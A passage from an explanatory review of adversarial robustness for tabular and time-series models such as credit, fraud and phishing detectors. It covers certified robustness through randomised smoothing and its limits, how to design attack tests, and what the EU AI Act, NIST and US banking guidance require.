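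*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) limits how far a smoothed numerical forecast can move from the model's own output, so an operator can calculate the limit when the forecast is made. *TrajRS* (2026) certifies forecasts of where pedestrians will walk. It defines safety by the distance from the path they actually take, which is useful in a test but not in a live system, where that path is still unknown. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extends smoothing to anomaly detectors, so the guarantee covers the alarm instead of the forecast.

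Smoothing takes many model runs for every input. This is practical for a credit model that runs in milliseconds, but a weather service would have to repeat a whole forecast hundreds of times. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but give only marginal guarantees, which hold on average across inputs. These are less reassuring than guarantees for each input, because an attacker chooses which inputs to attack.

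### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer will stay the same, but the answer may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the same answer with the same confidence for every input. All its answers could be certified, though many would be wrong.

The guarantee also applies to the data the model receives, even if that data has already been altered. If a borrower with a true income of $40,000 has added $60,000 to it, the software certifies the approval for incomes near $100,000. Similarly, if someone heats a thermometer, the certificate covers a forecast based on the wrong temperature. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates cannot be used to distinguish an attacked input from a genuine one. They add that only trusted users should see certificates, because attackers can use published ones to learn where to search.

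An attack that exceeds the certified radius may or may not succeed. The proof also covers only one way of measuring the change. For example, a proof that covers changes to a day's readings up to a certain total size may not cover shifting them all by an hour, because the shift can alter many values greatly.

### How to test a model's resistance

A test should begin by stating who the attacker is, which fields they can change, what they know and what they want. The attacker's knowledge greatly affects the result. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, attackers with an exact copy of TabPFNv2's context reduced its detection of bad loans to 9.2%, while those with only a tenth of the examples reduced it to 46.0%.

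*FraudBench* showed that the attack has to obey the rules for valid records while it searches for altered inputs. Simonetto and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, a network's resistance to unconstrained attacks did not predict its resistance to attacks that obey those rules.

The attacker should also know about the defence and try to beat it. Djilani and colleagues trained one version of TabPFNv2's context against a gradient attack on phishing pages. The model recognised 94.7% of the pages under that attack but only 25.9% under the stronger combined attack, almost the same as with no defence. Search attacks also need enough time, so a tester should keep increasing the effort until the result stops getting worse. On the same task, allowing 200 rounds instead of 50 more than halved the share of phishing pages that the undefended foundation models recognised.

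Tree models need black-box attacks because gradient-based attacks do not work on them. The constrained search cut the share of bad loans that XGBoost flagged from 67.9% to 10.3%, using only valid records. Attacks computed on a neural network and then applied to XGBoost cut it to 10.2%. That network was trained on the same loans as XGBoost, whereas an outsider would have to use similar data.

An average attack success rate can hide a vulnerable group. If attacks change the decision for 2% of 9,000 salaried applicants and 40% of 1,000 self-employed ones, the overall rate is only 5.8%. Self-employed applicants may well be the more vulnerable group, because a lender often has to rely more on what they declare. Testers should also report how many honest applicants in each group the defended model refuses.

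Finally, the test should measure the harm caused by wrong decisions. Suppose one model lets through 100 false payments worth $50 each and another lets through 10 worth $2,000 each. The second has the lower attack success rate, but its errors lose $20,000, compared with $5,000 for the first. For a power grid, the equivalent measure would be unmet demand or added cost, and for a hospital, the number of patients who get the wrong treatment.

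### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no perturbation budget or pass mark. It refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear how far it covers an applicant who lies on their own form.

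The Act treats models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for credit scoring and other listed uses to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences against evasion that have held up best, but notes that they reduce accuracy or require extra computing time.

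In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued model-risk guidance that advised banks to have people independent of its developers validate each model, and to test models over a wide range of inputs, including extreme values. A bank could follow that advice carefully and still miss an attack that makes small, well-chosen changes to ordinary values.
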